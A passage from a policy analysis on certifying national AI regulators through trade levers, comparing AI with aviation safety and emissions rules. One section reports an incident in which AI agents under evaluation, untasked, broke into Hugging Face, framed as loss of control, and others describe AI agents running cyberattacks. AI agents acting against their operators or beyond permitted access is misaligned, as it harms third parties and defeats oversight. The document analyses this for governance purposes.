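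The new rule also shows how exclusion can harm third countries. The United States, citing the risk of diversion, now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. An honest data-centre operator in Malaysia could lose business because other people smuggle chips.

### Model weights and services

Export controls on model weights are hard to enforce because weights are just files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive or cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under four hours. The United States created an export classification for some model weights in January 2025. The next administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the government formally removed the classification in November 2026.

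China is moving in the other direction. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit 14 exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and restrict another 26. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese news magazine, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

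- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. So the draft leaves open the two ways most foreigners use Chinese models. It could even encourage developers to publish their weights, since foreign customers could then run the models on their own servers without the developer needing the licence.

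China has more control over companies than over files. In 2025 the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal had been cancelled.

A developer can also refuse to serve customers in an uncertified state. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and they can enforce this by checking internet addresses, payment details and company ownership. Customers still get access through resellers and false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude to train their own models. A government that ordered such refusals would mostly hurt ordinary users, while the developers it wanted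 to influence would probably still get access.

### Whether trade law allows exclusion

WTO members have promised not to treat one member's goods worse than another's, and generally not to ban imports or exports. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that restrictions on AI from uncertified states are still lawful on their face. The agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Both also let governments act to protect their essential security interests. A third agreement, on technical barriers to trade, lets governments set safety requirements for products and encourages them to base these on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

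A restriction might still have to pass the WTO's "necessity test". Judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass if they were effective. The ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would struggle to meet that condition, because customs officers cannot enforce it, so it would contribute little to safety while burdening every manufacturer.

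The closest precedent is a 1989 law under which the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled that the United States had applied it arbitrarily. Among other faults, officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and had rejected shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods in the waters of uncertified countries. The United States then began accepting other programmes that worked as well as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised scheme.

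The shrimp rulings broadly support jurisdictional certification, but they suggest that the IAIO's members would have to accept different kinds of AI regulation and perhaps let a careful developer in an uncertified state qualify for market access on its own. Individual exemptions would be fairer, but they would also reduce the pressure on the developer's government, as the EU's exemptions for individual airlines do.

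Services raise a separate difficulty because each WTO member lists the service sectors it opens to foreigners, and many opened computer services in the 1990s without considering AI. The United States lost a case over online gambling in 2005 partly because it had opened "recreational services" without realising that this included betting. The judges accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A government that bans foreign AI for lack of oversight would similarly need to supervise its own developers at least as strictly.

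If a few friendly countries founded the IAIO, its rules might not count as international standards. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that a dolphin-protection agreement could not set international standards under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade because new countries could join only by invitation.

The most serious legal objection is to making certification conditional on enforcing the bans. Members would then have to ban safe AI from a well-supervised state only because that state traded with an uncertified one. They could hardly justify this as necessary to protect health. They could invoke security instead, but since 2019 WTO panels have insisted on checking whether the conditions for that exception exist. Invoking security would also make certification look more like an alliance than a technical judgement.

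In practice, fear of retaliation may restrain governments more than the law does. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually stall the case by appealing. A state that loses its certificate can retaliate immediately, and China has many exports it could withhold. Its commerce ministry publicly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies within a week of proposing its own export controls, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported.

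### The levers ranked

The table lists first the levers that would be most useful to a certification regime. This order is a judgement that favours levers that officials can enforce and that put pressure on developers and their governments. Cost means the cost to the state that uses the lever.

| Rank | Lever | Reach | Detectability of breaches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban on sale | Wide, but misses free downloads | High for companies with a local presence | Medium, or high if local firms depend on the model |
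| 2 | Cloud computing | Wide, if the main host states take part | Medium, or high with identity checks | Medium |
| 3 | Advanced chips | Wide, but only a few states can use it | Medium | High for exporters |
| 4 | Public procurement | Narrow | High | Low |
| 5 | Chip-making machines | Narrow, and slow to take effect | High | High for a few exporters |
| 6 | App-store removal | Medium | High | Low |
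| 7 | Refusing AI services | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 8 | Blocking websites and interfaces | Medium | Low once users have VPNs | Medium |
| 9 | Model weights | Narrow, since published models escape | Low | Low to medium |
| 10 | Ban on goods designed with uncertified AI | Very wide | Very low | Very high |

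## Whether AI gives states aviation's reasons to comply

A government will accept a sales ban, or the loss of rented computing power, if following the rules would be worse for it. Few governments face that choice in aviation, because most want what the rules provide. AI gives them some, but not all, of the same reasons to comply.

### Matching others and holding back

The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), distinguished two problems that lead states to make rules together. In a coordination problem, each state does best by matching the others. Similarly, drivers hardly care which side of the road they use as long as everybody uses the same one. A driver who ignores the convention immediately risks a collision, so the rule needs little enforcement.

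In a collaboration problem, each state gains by cheating whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off when everyone cheats than when nobody does. Overfishing a shared sea is an example. An agreement to stop it requires restraint from each state, and has to define cheating and include a way to catch it.

Aviation involves problems of both coordination and restraint. Radio procedures and runway markings are coordination problems. An airport has no reason to number its runways by its own system, because that would mostly confuse the pilots trying to land there. Inspection is closer to a restraint problem. A government that hires too few inspectors saves money immediately, and its airlines save on repairs, while some of the risk falls on foreign passengers and people living under the flight path. But the government's own citizens are on board too, so inspection is not a pure case of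 restraint.

Access to foreign airports gives states a reason to pay for proper inspection, because Britain can bar a Kenyan airline from London's runways if Kenya does not. Stein calls an arrangement self-enforcing only if a state that cheats is hurt by the cheating itself, rather than by how other states respond. Runway markings meet that test, but inspection does not, because some government has to refuse the airline.

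States have weaker reasons to comply when ICAO asks them to limit carbon emissions. Aircraft produce about 2.5 per cent of the world's carbon emissions, and a country that limits its airlines' emissions pays the whole cost but gets a small share of the benefit. According to Microsoft's chapter on ICAO, the EU grew so impatient with the talks that it designed its own emissions trading scheme to cover foreign airlines. ICAO then reached a compromise called CORSIA, which phases in limits on emissions. As of 2024, China and Russia had refused to join the voluntary phase, which runs through 2026, arguing that CORSIA's deadlines would penalise developing countries. They said they would take part when the scheme becomes mandatory in 2027. The EU threatened to bring back its own scheme if CORSIA fell behind schedule.

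ICAO's members agree on safety standards fairly easily but struggled to negotiate CORSIA, the carbon offsetting scheme for international flights, so the difficulty probably lies in the problem rather than the organisation. An AI body modelled closely on ICAO could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether AI safety turns out to be more like aviation safety or more like aviation emissions.

### How AI differs from flying

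| | Civil aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for foreign territory | Complete, for any international flight | Low, since a developer can serve users from abroad |
| Need for technical compatibility | High, because every crew and control tower must understand each other | Moderate, mainly where one company's software has to work with another's |
| Visibility of failure | The public usually learns of a crash within hours | Users may not notice a fault, and a developer can hide one |
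| Who bears the harm | Mostly the airline's own passengers and crew | Often people with no link to the developer or its country |
| Size of the home market | Too small in most countries to support a large airline | Large enough in the United States and China to support leading developers |
| Military value | Low for an airliner, and the treaty excludes military aircraft | High, and one model can serve both civilians and armies |

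Only technical compatibility gives AI much of aviation's natural pressure to conform, and even there the pressure is weaker.

Governments can punish another state only for the failures they know about. In 2015 a Metrojet airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport, as Trager and colleagues recount. Britain knew without an audit that something had gone wrong. In AI, however, competition gives companies and governments a reason to conceal what their models can do, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026).

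AI's military value is the biggest problem, because it divides leading powers that largely agree about civil aviation. In her chapter for Microsoft, Morse warns that concern for reputation may not be enough to make states comply when their interests differ greatly, and that even a strong legal regime is unlikely to override core security concerns.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends borrowing from ICAO's standards, incident investigations and audits, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. That seems right, because a government would have to create by law much of the pressure to comply that geography creates for aviation.

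### A rough condition for compliance

A state has reason to follow an international rule when

**pM + S > C + A**

where

- p is the chance that other states will exclude it if it ignores the rule,
- M is the value of the foreign markets it would lose,
- S is the gain in safety at home,
- C is the cost of complying, and
- A is the strategic advantage of ignoring the rule.

The two cases below are illustrative. The numbers are invented and have no units, so only their relative sizes matter.

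| | Small exporter | Large power |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| M | 10 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 6 |
| pM + S | 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 | 0.3 × 4 + 2 = 3.2 |
| C + A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Outcome | Complies | Ignores the rule |

The small exporter is much better off complying. It would comply as long as the chance of exclusion stayed above 0.3, so its trading partners would not need to enforce the rule consistently.

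Better enforcement would not be enough to make the large power comply. Even if exclusion were certain, the left-hand side of the inequality would rise only to 6 for the large power, still short of 9. If the chance of exclusion stayed at 0.3, the large power would comply only if foreign markets were worth more than 23 to it, instead of 4. A certifier that wanted to persuade it would do better to try to reduce A, the advantage the large power sees in ignoring the rules.

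More precisely, the condition depends on how much compliance *reduces* the chance of exclusion. Russia's airlines kept flying improperly registered aircraft partly because the countries that objected most had already shut them out over the war, so obeying the rules would not have restored their access. Similarly, in AI, suppose the small exporter faces a 0.8 chance of exclusion if it ignores the rules and a 0.6 chance if it follows them, because some governments distrust it for political reasons. The difference is 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3, so the exporter no longer has enough reason to comply. Governments that use certification to punish rivals would make it less effective at improving safety.

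The large power's choice also affects the small exporter's. If the large power accounts for 70 per cent of the exporter's foreign sales, stays outside the scheme and keeps buying, only 3 of the exporter's 10 units are at risk. The left-hand side falls to 0.8 × 3 + 1 = 3.4, below the 4 that compliance costs. Requiring certified states to enforce the bans would raise p, but it would not put the other 7 units at risk.

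A real government doesn't add up its interests like this, because different groups hold them. Exporters bear the loss of a market, the finance ministry pays for the regulator, and the armed forces want the models. The condition still helps identify which term an argument is about.

### Why the leading powers may refuse

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to propose terms the others could accept. The essay describes three main obstacles.

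The United States needs little from other countries and could use its own institutions to change how its companies build AI. It had no AI standards of its own to spread, so it lacked the reason some people had hoped would lead it to support international rules. China could not lead a successful scheme without equally strong American support, because governments that followed China would risk losing access to American chips and models.

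Verification is risky for both powers because it could expose their developers' secrets. Leicht observes that past efforts to harmonise civil technology avoided sharing security-relevant information. AI oversight probably can't avoid it, which makes it more like disarmament than aviation.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and they keep changing their minds. If a negotiation began with deepfakes and shifted to military power, it would have to start again, because the officials who made the early compromises would no longer be in charge. Leicht says this nearly happened to the EU AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once national leaders took an interest.

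Some of Leicht's 2025 argument is now out of date, though the objection about secrets is as strong as it was. The stronger proposals now in Congress would give the United States a standard it could ask other countries to match. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have also signed the Chinese-led WAICO agreement despite the risk of displeasing the United States. Their signing is weak evidence against Leicht because WAICO requires almost nothing of its members.

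Writers disagree about whether rivalry makes cooperation impossible or only difficult. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best if it races while its rival holds back, and worst if it holds back alone, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) largely agrees, and considers coordination on AI harder than it was on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it also cites research in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions, and an argument by Katzke and Futerman that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" instead.

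In a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back together than win the race, and it races only because it fears the other will. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and standard-setting as coordination. That division seems sensible, because "AI governance" covers all three activities.

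An international body has to penalize cheating if rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would cheat even if it were sure the other would comply. In a trust dilemma, the body mainly has to give each rival proof that the other is complying.

The condition can include the value of a rival's restraint. If each power will comply only while the other does, the large power also obtains its rival's restraint by complying. To close the gap in the example, that restraint would have to be worth more than 9 − 3.2 = 5.8, nearly as much as the strategic advantage the large power gives up. A government that thought its rival's unregulated AI could cause a catastrophe might well value restraint that highly. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing global catastrophes, and in stopping smaller groups from threatening them with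 openly published models. But none of them would limit its own AI in exchange for restraint it could not verify.

### What could make compliance pay

Dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing gives most countries a strong reason to cooperate. Leicht thinks no "AI middle power" wants to risk its access to American computing power. Certification that guaranteed a supply of chips would be valuable to such a country, even though some chips get past export controls.

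The United States holds this leverage, though, not a certifier. Washington can already trade chips for whatever it wants, and it may prefer base rights or factories to better AI regulation. The leverage also works only if governments understand what they stand to lose. A short-lived American rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Leicht was struck by how little the countries outside the top tier, such as India, did to contest their position, even though they depended on American chips.

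Companies that sell worldwide would rather follow one set of rules than many. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, many multinationals decided it was more efficient to apply similar standards everywhere than to manage different rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Businesses could press governments for common AI rules for the same reason. But lax common rules would give them this consistency as well as strict ones would, and many developers would probably prefer lax ones.

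AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, need compatibility in a way that is closer to aviation. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, in November 2024, and its main competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months without any government ordering them to. The protocol is self-enforcing in Stein's terms, because a developer whose agents cannot connect to other companies' tools loses customers immediately.

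A protocol for connecting AI agents to other software does little for safety, because an agent can follow it perfectly while emptying somebody's bank account. To copy aviation, governments or companies would have to attach a safety condition to the connection. A bank's software could, for example, reject any agent that lacked a cryptographic credential showing that its developer answered to a certified regulator. The developer would then need a certified regulator to reach the bank's customers, much as an airline needs a competent regulator to fly to London.

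Credential checks on AI agents are the most promising equivalent of airports for AI oversight, because software can run them automatically at every transaction. They would cover only agents that identify themselves and want to deal with reputable businesses. A fraudster's agent could pretend to be a human customer. The United States and China could also build separate credential systems if neither trusted the other to issue credentials. They would lose some trade, but far less than if their aircraft could not land in each other's countries.

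Fear of accidents could raise S, the safety a government expects to gain at home. In the example, the large power would comply if S rose from 2 to just under 8. Aviation rules have often followed crashes. Leicht expects AI agreements to arise the same way, as narrow responses to a crisis, and compares them with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Governments signed that treaty only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships.

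An AI accident could also push states the other way. A model that breaks into a power company's computers by mistake shows that the technology is dangerous, but unlike a plane crash, it also shows that the technology works as a weapon, so A may rise along with S. Leicht advises having short, separate proposals ready for such an accident, because leaders negotiating through the night will not read a plan for a whole institution. A minimum standard for testing models would suit this better than the full IAIO.

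### How far EU rules have spread

The nearest real test of market access as an incentive is the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to countries that trade with the EU. *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively forecast that the coming AI Act would spread both through companies changing the products they sell outside the EU and through other governments passing similar laws.

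Companies have moved further than governments so far. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures by 2,973 companies, and that 47 per cent of those that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based" but strongest where companies had most to gain in the market. That fits the condition above, since M is larger for a firm with many European customers. The evidence is modest, because a company can cite a law in its annual report without changing any product.

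The Brussels effect also doesn't show that foreign governments are regulating better. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four effects that people lump together under that name, one of which is that some EU laws apply to companies abroad. An American developer that follows the Act to sell in Europe is obeying European law, and its own regulator may have done nothing.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has passed two AI laws modeled on Europe's, though analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them. The study found only two other countries drafting similar frameworks, Brazil and Canada, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compared AI laws in the jurisdictions that had introduced the most, including China, Russia and the United States,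 and found that their approaches differ significantly.

The GDPR did much better. Trager and colleagues credit it with affecting company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. Critics of the EU also accept that market access influences governments. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that countries feel compelled to adopt European digital rules to keep their access, and that data protection laws like the GDPR have hurt innovation in poorer countries. If ITIF is right about the harm, C is high for the countries with the least money to spend on a regulator.

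One likely reason for the difference is that under the GDPR, a foreign government that improves its law can win an EU adequacy decision on data transfers, which benefits every firm in the country. The AI Act offers no such status. To sell in Europe, a developer has to meet the Act's requirements itself, whatever the law in its home country, so its government gains no extra access by copying the Act.

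The IAIO would judge countries, as the adequacy decisions do, so the Act's slow spread is weaker evidence against the IAIO than it first appears. But far more countries have passed data protection laws than have met the EU's test. Market access seems to be good at getting governments to pass laws, but a certifier would need them to build regulators that work.

### What makes treaties work

The 2022 treaty review that the IAIO's designers cite in support of using trade is the broadest evidence available on whether treaties have any effect. Steven Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The studies measured very different things, so the team converted their results to a common statistical scale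 before combining them.

The review found that treaties worked in trade and finance but had no measurable effect overall on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. According to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties in those five fields had better results if they included enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

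ICAO's audits are a form of oversight and transparency, and the study suggests that they would achieve little if no country ever barred an airline. Publishing audits of AI regulators may therefore not be enough. The IAIO also borrows from the International Maritime Organization, and the study found no measurable effect from maritime treaties. That result is an average across all maritime treaties in the study, so it may hide better results where ports can detain ships.

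The success of trade treaties is also relevant to AI because countries have a reason to cheat on them. Stein points out that any country can gain by raising its own barriers while the others keep theirs low, and that when all of them did so in the 1930s, trade collapsed. Countries can discourage cheating by withholding the benefits of open trade from a cheat, but they can't withhold the benefits of a stable climate or of a world without engineered pandemics. The IAIO tries to attach a safety duty, whose benefits nobody can withhold, to trade, so that members can withhold the benefits of trade from a country that breaks the duty.

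Weak evidence suggests that trade agreements can serve other goals. Studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour and easier migration to new members, two of the largest intended effects among the studies of social outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, by contrast, was associated with more child labour. However, trade may have reduced child labour by making families richer, in which case the result would be little evidence of whether a threat of exclusion can improve regulation.

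The study cannot show whether enforcement causes compliance, because governments may agree to strong penalties only when they already intend to obey. In that case, the treaty would have worked without the penalties. The 224 studies also cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence.

Two further findings favour starting an AI body with a few governments that trade heavily with one another. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, though part of the difference may be that UN agencies take on problems that economic organisations avoid. Effects also tended to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew, perhaps because each additional government had some provision it wanted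 to weaken.

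## AI harms that cross borders without trade

When the European Union bans an airline, the airline's aircraft stay away, so they cannot crash on a European city. This protects Europeans even if the airline's government does nothing, though the lost business gives that government a reason to supervise the airline better. Kyrgyzstan took 20 years to get all its airlines off the EU's list, and the ban protected Europe throughout.

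A ban protects a country only if the danger arrives through something the state can refuse to admit. Malaysia could not have made flight MH17 any safer by banning every Russian airline, because a missile shot it down, and missiles don't need permission to enter. Cyberattacks and pathogens don't need permission either. A government can still threaten to restrict other trade with the country they come from, but that protects nobody until that country gives in.

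The victim of an AI attack may never have been a customer of the system's developer. Microsoft points out that somebody in one country could misuse an AI system from another to harm people in a third. Even if the third country had banned the system, the attack could still happen.

### Seven routes

| Route | Does refusing entry block the harm? | Does a threat to other trade deter it? |
|---|---|---|
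| Downloaded open weights | Only in products that companies sell openly | Partly, for future releases |
| Stolen weights | No | Partly, by rewarding better security |
| Attacks launched from abroad | No | Hardly |
| Biological misuse | Only some misuse by the state's own residents | Partly, by rewarding tests and safeguards |
| Models used only inside their developer | No | Yes, if certification covers internal use and the developer sells other products abroad |
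| Loss of control over an AI system | Only if the system is part of an imported product | Partly, by rewarding careful testing |
| Military programmes | No | No, because certification would not cover them |

An importing state can fine a company that sells a product built on a banned open-weight model. It can do little about a resident who downloads the model and runs it at home, and nothing about someone who runs it abroad. The threat of lost trade might persuade a government to make its developers test models before publishing them, but it comes too late for models already published.

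*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, which nuclear chain reactions need and governments can control because they are scarce. Chips come closest, but trained models are software that can be copied, and companies often profit from spreading them widely. The article concludes that ICAO is a better model for AI oversight than the International Atomic Energy Agency. But countries follow ICAO's standards largely because other countries can refuse their aircraft, so the lack of anything to withhold is a problem for the aviation model too.

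Someone stealing model weights would probably choose a leading model, which might come from a certified state with strict rules. Once the thief has removed the safeguards, the developer's good record no longer protects anyone. Certification could still require developers to guard their weights better, and the state where the theft happened could lose trade if they did not. But a criminal gang has no exports to restrict, and a foreign intelligence service may leave too little evidence for anyone to punish its government.

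**Biological misuse.** A ban on foreign chatbots might stop a few residents from getting advice on making a pathogen. It would not stop someone abroad, and travellers could then bring a contagious disease into the country. The threat of losing sales gives developers a reason to test their models for such advice and block it. Most might do so, but an attacker might need only one capable model without safeguards.

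Trager and colleagues left military AI out of the IAIO because they expected the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI and thought military arms control would take longer, though civilian oversight could be a testing ground for it. The exclusion creates a loophole because a government could put a private developer's most dangerous project beyond the certifier's oversight by moving it under military authority.

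### The autumn rise in attacks with open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

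ISACA, a professional association for information security, describes attacks in which a Chinese-backed group used Anthropic's Claude. AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in each operation, and people stepped in at four to six points per intrusion. A British ban on uncertified AI would have made almost no difference to these attacks. Attackers abroad don't buy their models in Britain, and a model they reach through an illegal reseller may come from a certified state.

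Threatening trade would not help much more. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75 per cent of them had links to states. Those incidents came before the autumn rise, and they may not all have involved AI. But a government willing to attack a hospital or a power company has already accepted some risk to its relations with Britain, and losing an AI certificate would add little to that risk.

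The NCSC warns more about the number of attacks than about new kinds of attack. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Fixing their own systems would therefore protect British organisations better than government certification of foreign regulators would.

That may change as open models improve. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to build their own advanced hacking AI in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. Britain's AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of leading closed ones, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If the institute is right, groups with modest skills could attempt attacks they cannot carry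 out now.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype "not intended for release".

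The case combines internal use with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they fail to stop it. OpenAI was not exporting the prototype, so no government could have refused to import it.

No regulator was clearly responsible for preventing the attack. Neither the federal testing centre nor California's officials can approve or refuse a model, and the EU AI Act exempts most research before release. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so this gap in oversight existed even without a border between them.

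California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the authority that eventually acted. He opened an investigation after the attack, which he now describes as "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta considers the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

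OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other labs have the same problem, a regulator that supervises all of them would address it better than a lawsuit against one.

Certification would have mattered only if the certifier's standards covered internal models. The IAIO's sample rules do, since they require a licence before training. Under those rules, a regulator would have known about the prototype and could have asked how OpenAI planned to contain it. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If some of those happened before July and OpenAI had been required to report them, the regulator would also have had earlier warnings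 and good reason to send inspectors.

They might still have missed the danger. OpenAI knew its systems better than any inspector could, and its safeguards failed. Even after the incident, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days on the company's premises to understand it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

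The threat of exclusion could have worked through OpenAI's other products. If the IAIO had refused to certify the United States until somebody supervised internal testing, OpenAI could have lost foreign customers for models that had nothing to do with the attack. That risk would have given the company a strong reason to ask Congress for a regulator. But the other members would have had to give up some of the world's best models over a danger that, before July, many of them might have considered hypothetical.

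### Aviation's carbon emissions

Aviation has a similar problem with carbon dioxide. The EU can turn away a foreign airline, but carbon dioxide from that airline's flights elsewhere still warms Europe. CORSIA, the offsetting scheme that ICAO's Assembly adopted in 2016, has airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to make up for some of their own emissions. From 2028 they will have to buy offsets for emissions above 85 per cent of their 2019 level, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. If airlines on the covered routes emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and 110 million in a later year, they would have to offset 25 million.

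CORSIA met resistance that safety rules did not, because a government that joins raises its own airlines' costs, mostly for the benefit of other countries. If a government stays out, its airlines still keep their foreign routes, which they might lose if it supervised their safety badly.

The EU had already tried to act alone. In 2008 it extended its emissions trading system to all international flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The system makes companies hand over an allowance for each tonne they emit. The EU was well placed to enforce this because every such flight used a European airport. But other governments objected fiercely, and in 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" and limited the charge to flights within the area. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, blamed international pressure, particularly from the United States.

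In *Europe and the ETS*, IATA's chief economist, Owens Thomsen (2026), describes the CORSIA agreement as the profound result that followed Europe's retreat. The EU's threat may also deserve some credit, because the EU had only suspended the wider charge and could bring it back.

The dispute returned in 2026. EU law required the European Commission to check whether CORSIA was strong enough for the Paris climate agreement and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. A campaign group cited by Euronews (2026) estimated that the scheme covered only about 60 per cent. On 17 July the Commission concluded that CORSIA failed the test and proposed charging flights from the European Economic Area to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029.

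The limit leaves out the countries most able to retaliate. GreenAir News reported that airlines would pay for flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not for flights to the United States, China, India and Brazil. China, India and Brazil had not joined CORSIA, so a rule meant to put pressure on outsiders would be expected to include them. Aoife O'Leary, who runs the environmental group Opportunity Green, said the Commission had "given in to bullies". The Commission says its proposal stays closely aligned with CORSIA and would deduct what airlines pay under that scheme.

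Even this narrower plan has drawn strong opposition. ICAO warned that it would undermine CORSIA and could charge airlines twice for the same emissions, though the deduction should prevent most of the double charging. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although the plan exempts every American flight. *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which both lie within the 5,000 kilometres, opposed the plan at ICAO's Assembly in November.

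Neither scheme is settled. According to ATC News' *Ten Years After CORSIA, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework for Aviation* (2026), more than 130 countries take part in CORSIA, which becomes compulsory in 2027, and the airline industry expects it to cover about 85 per cent of emissions from then on. That would meet the EU's 70 per cent test, but only if large countries that have stayed out join and comply. The EU's plan needs approval from member states and the European Parliament. The 2012 deferral expires on 31 December 2026, and Destination 2050, an industry alliance, warned that the wider charge would return automatically unless lawmakers extended the deferral.

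The EU controlled its airports, which gave it more power over foreign airlines than an importing state has over an attacker abroad. It still backed down in 2012, and in 2026 it proposed a rule that spares the most powerful countries. Governments using trade to change how other countries supervise open models would probably be tempted to spare powerful countries too, possibly including those that build the most dangerous models.

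### Whether certification still helps

A supporter of the IAIO could reply that certification can be useful without blocking an attack. If it makes developers test and guard their models better, fewer dangerous models will escape. That would benefit everyone, including people in countries that never joined.

An invented example shows how much this depends on the states that stay outside. Suppose ten countries can build a model that would seriously help a terrorist, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting one escape through theft or careless publication. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a year is:

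**1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent**

Now suppose nine countries join the IAIO and reduce their chances to 1 per cent each, while the tenth stays outside and changes nothing:

**1 − 0.99^9 × 0.95 ≈ 13 per cent**

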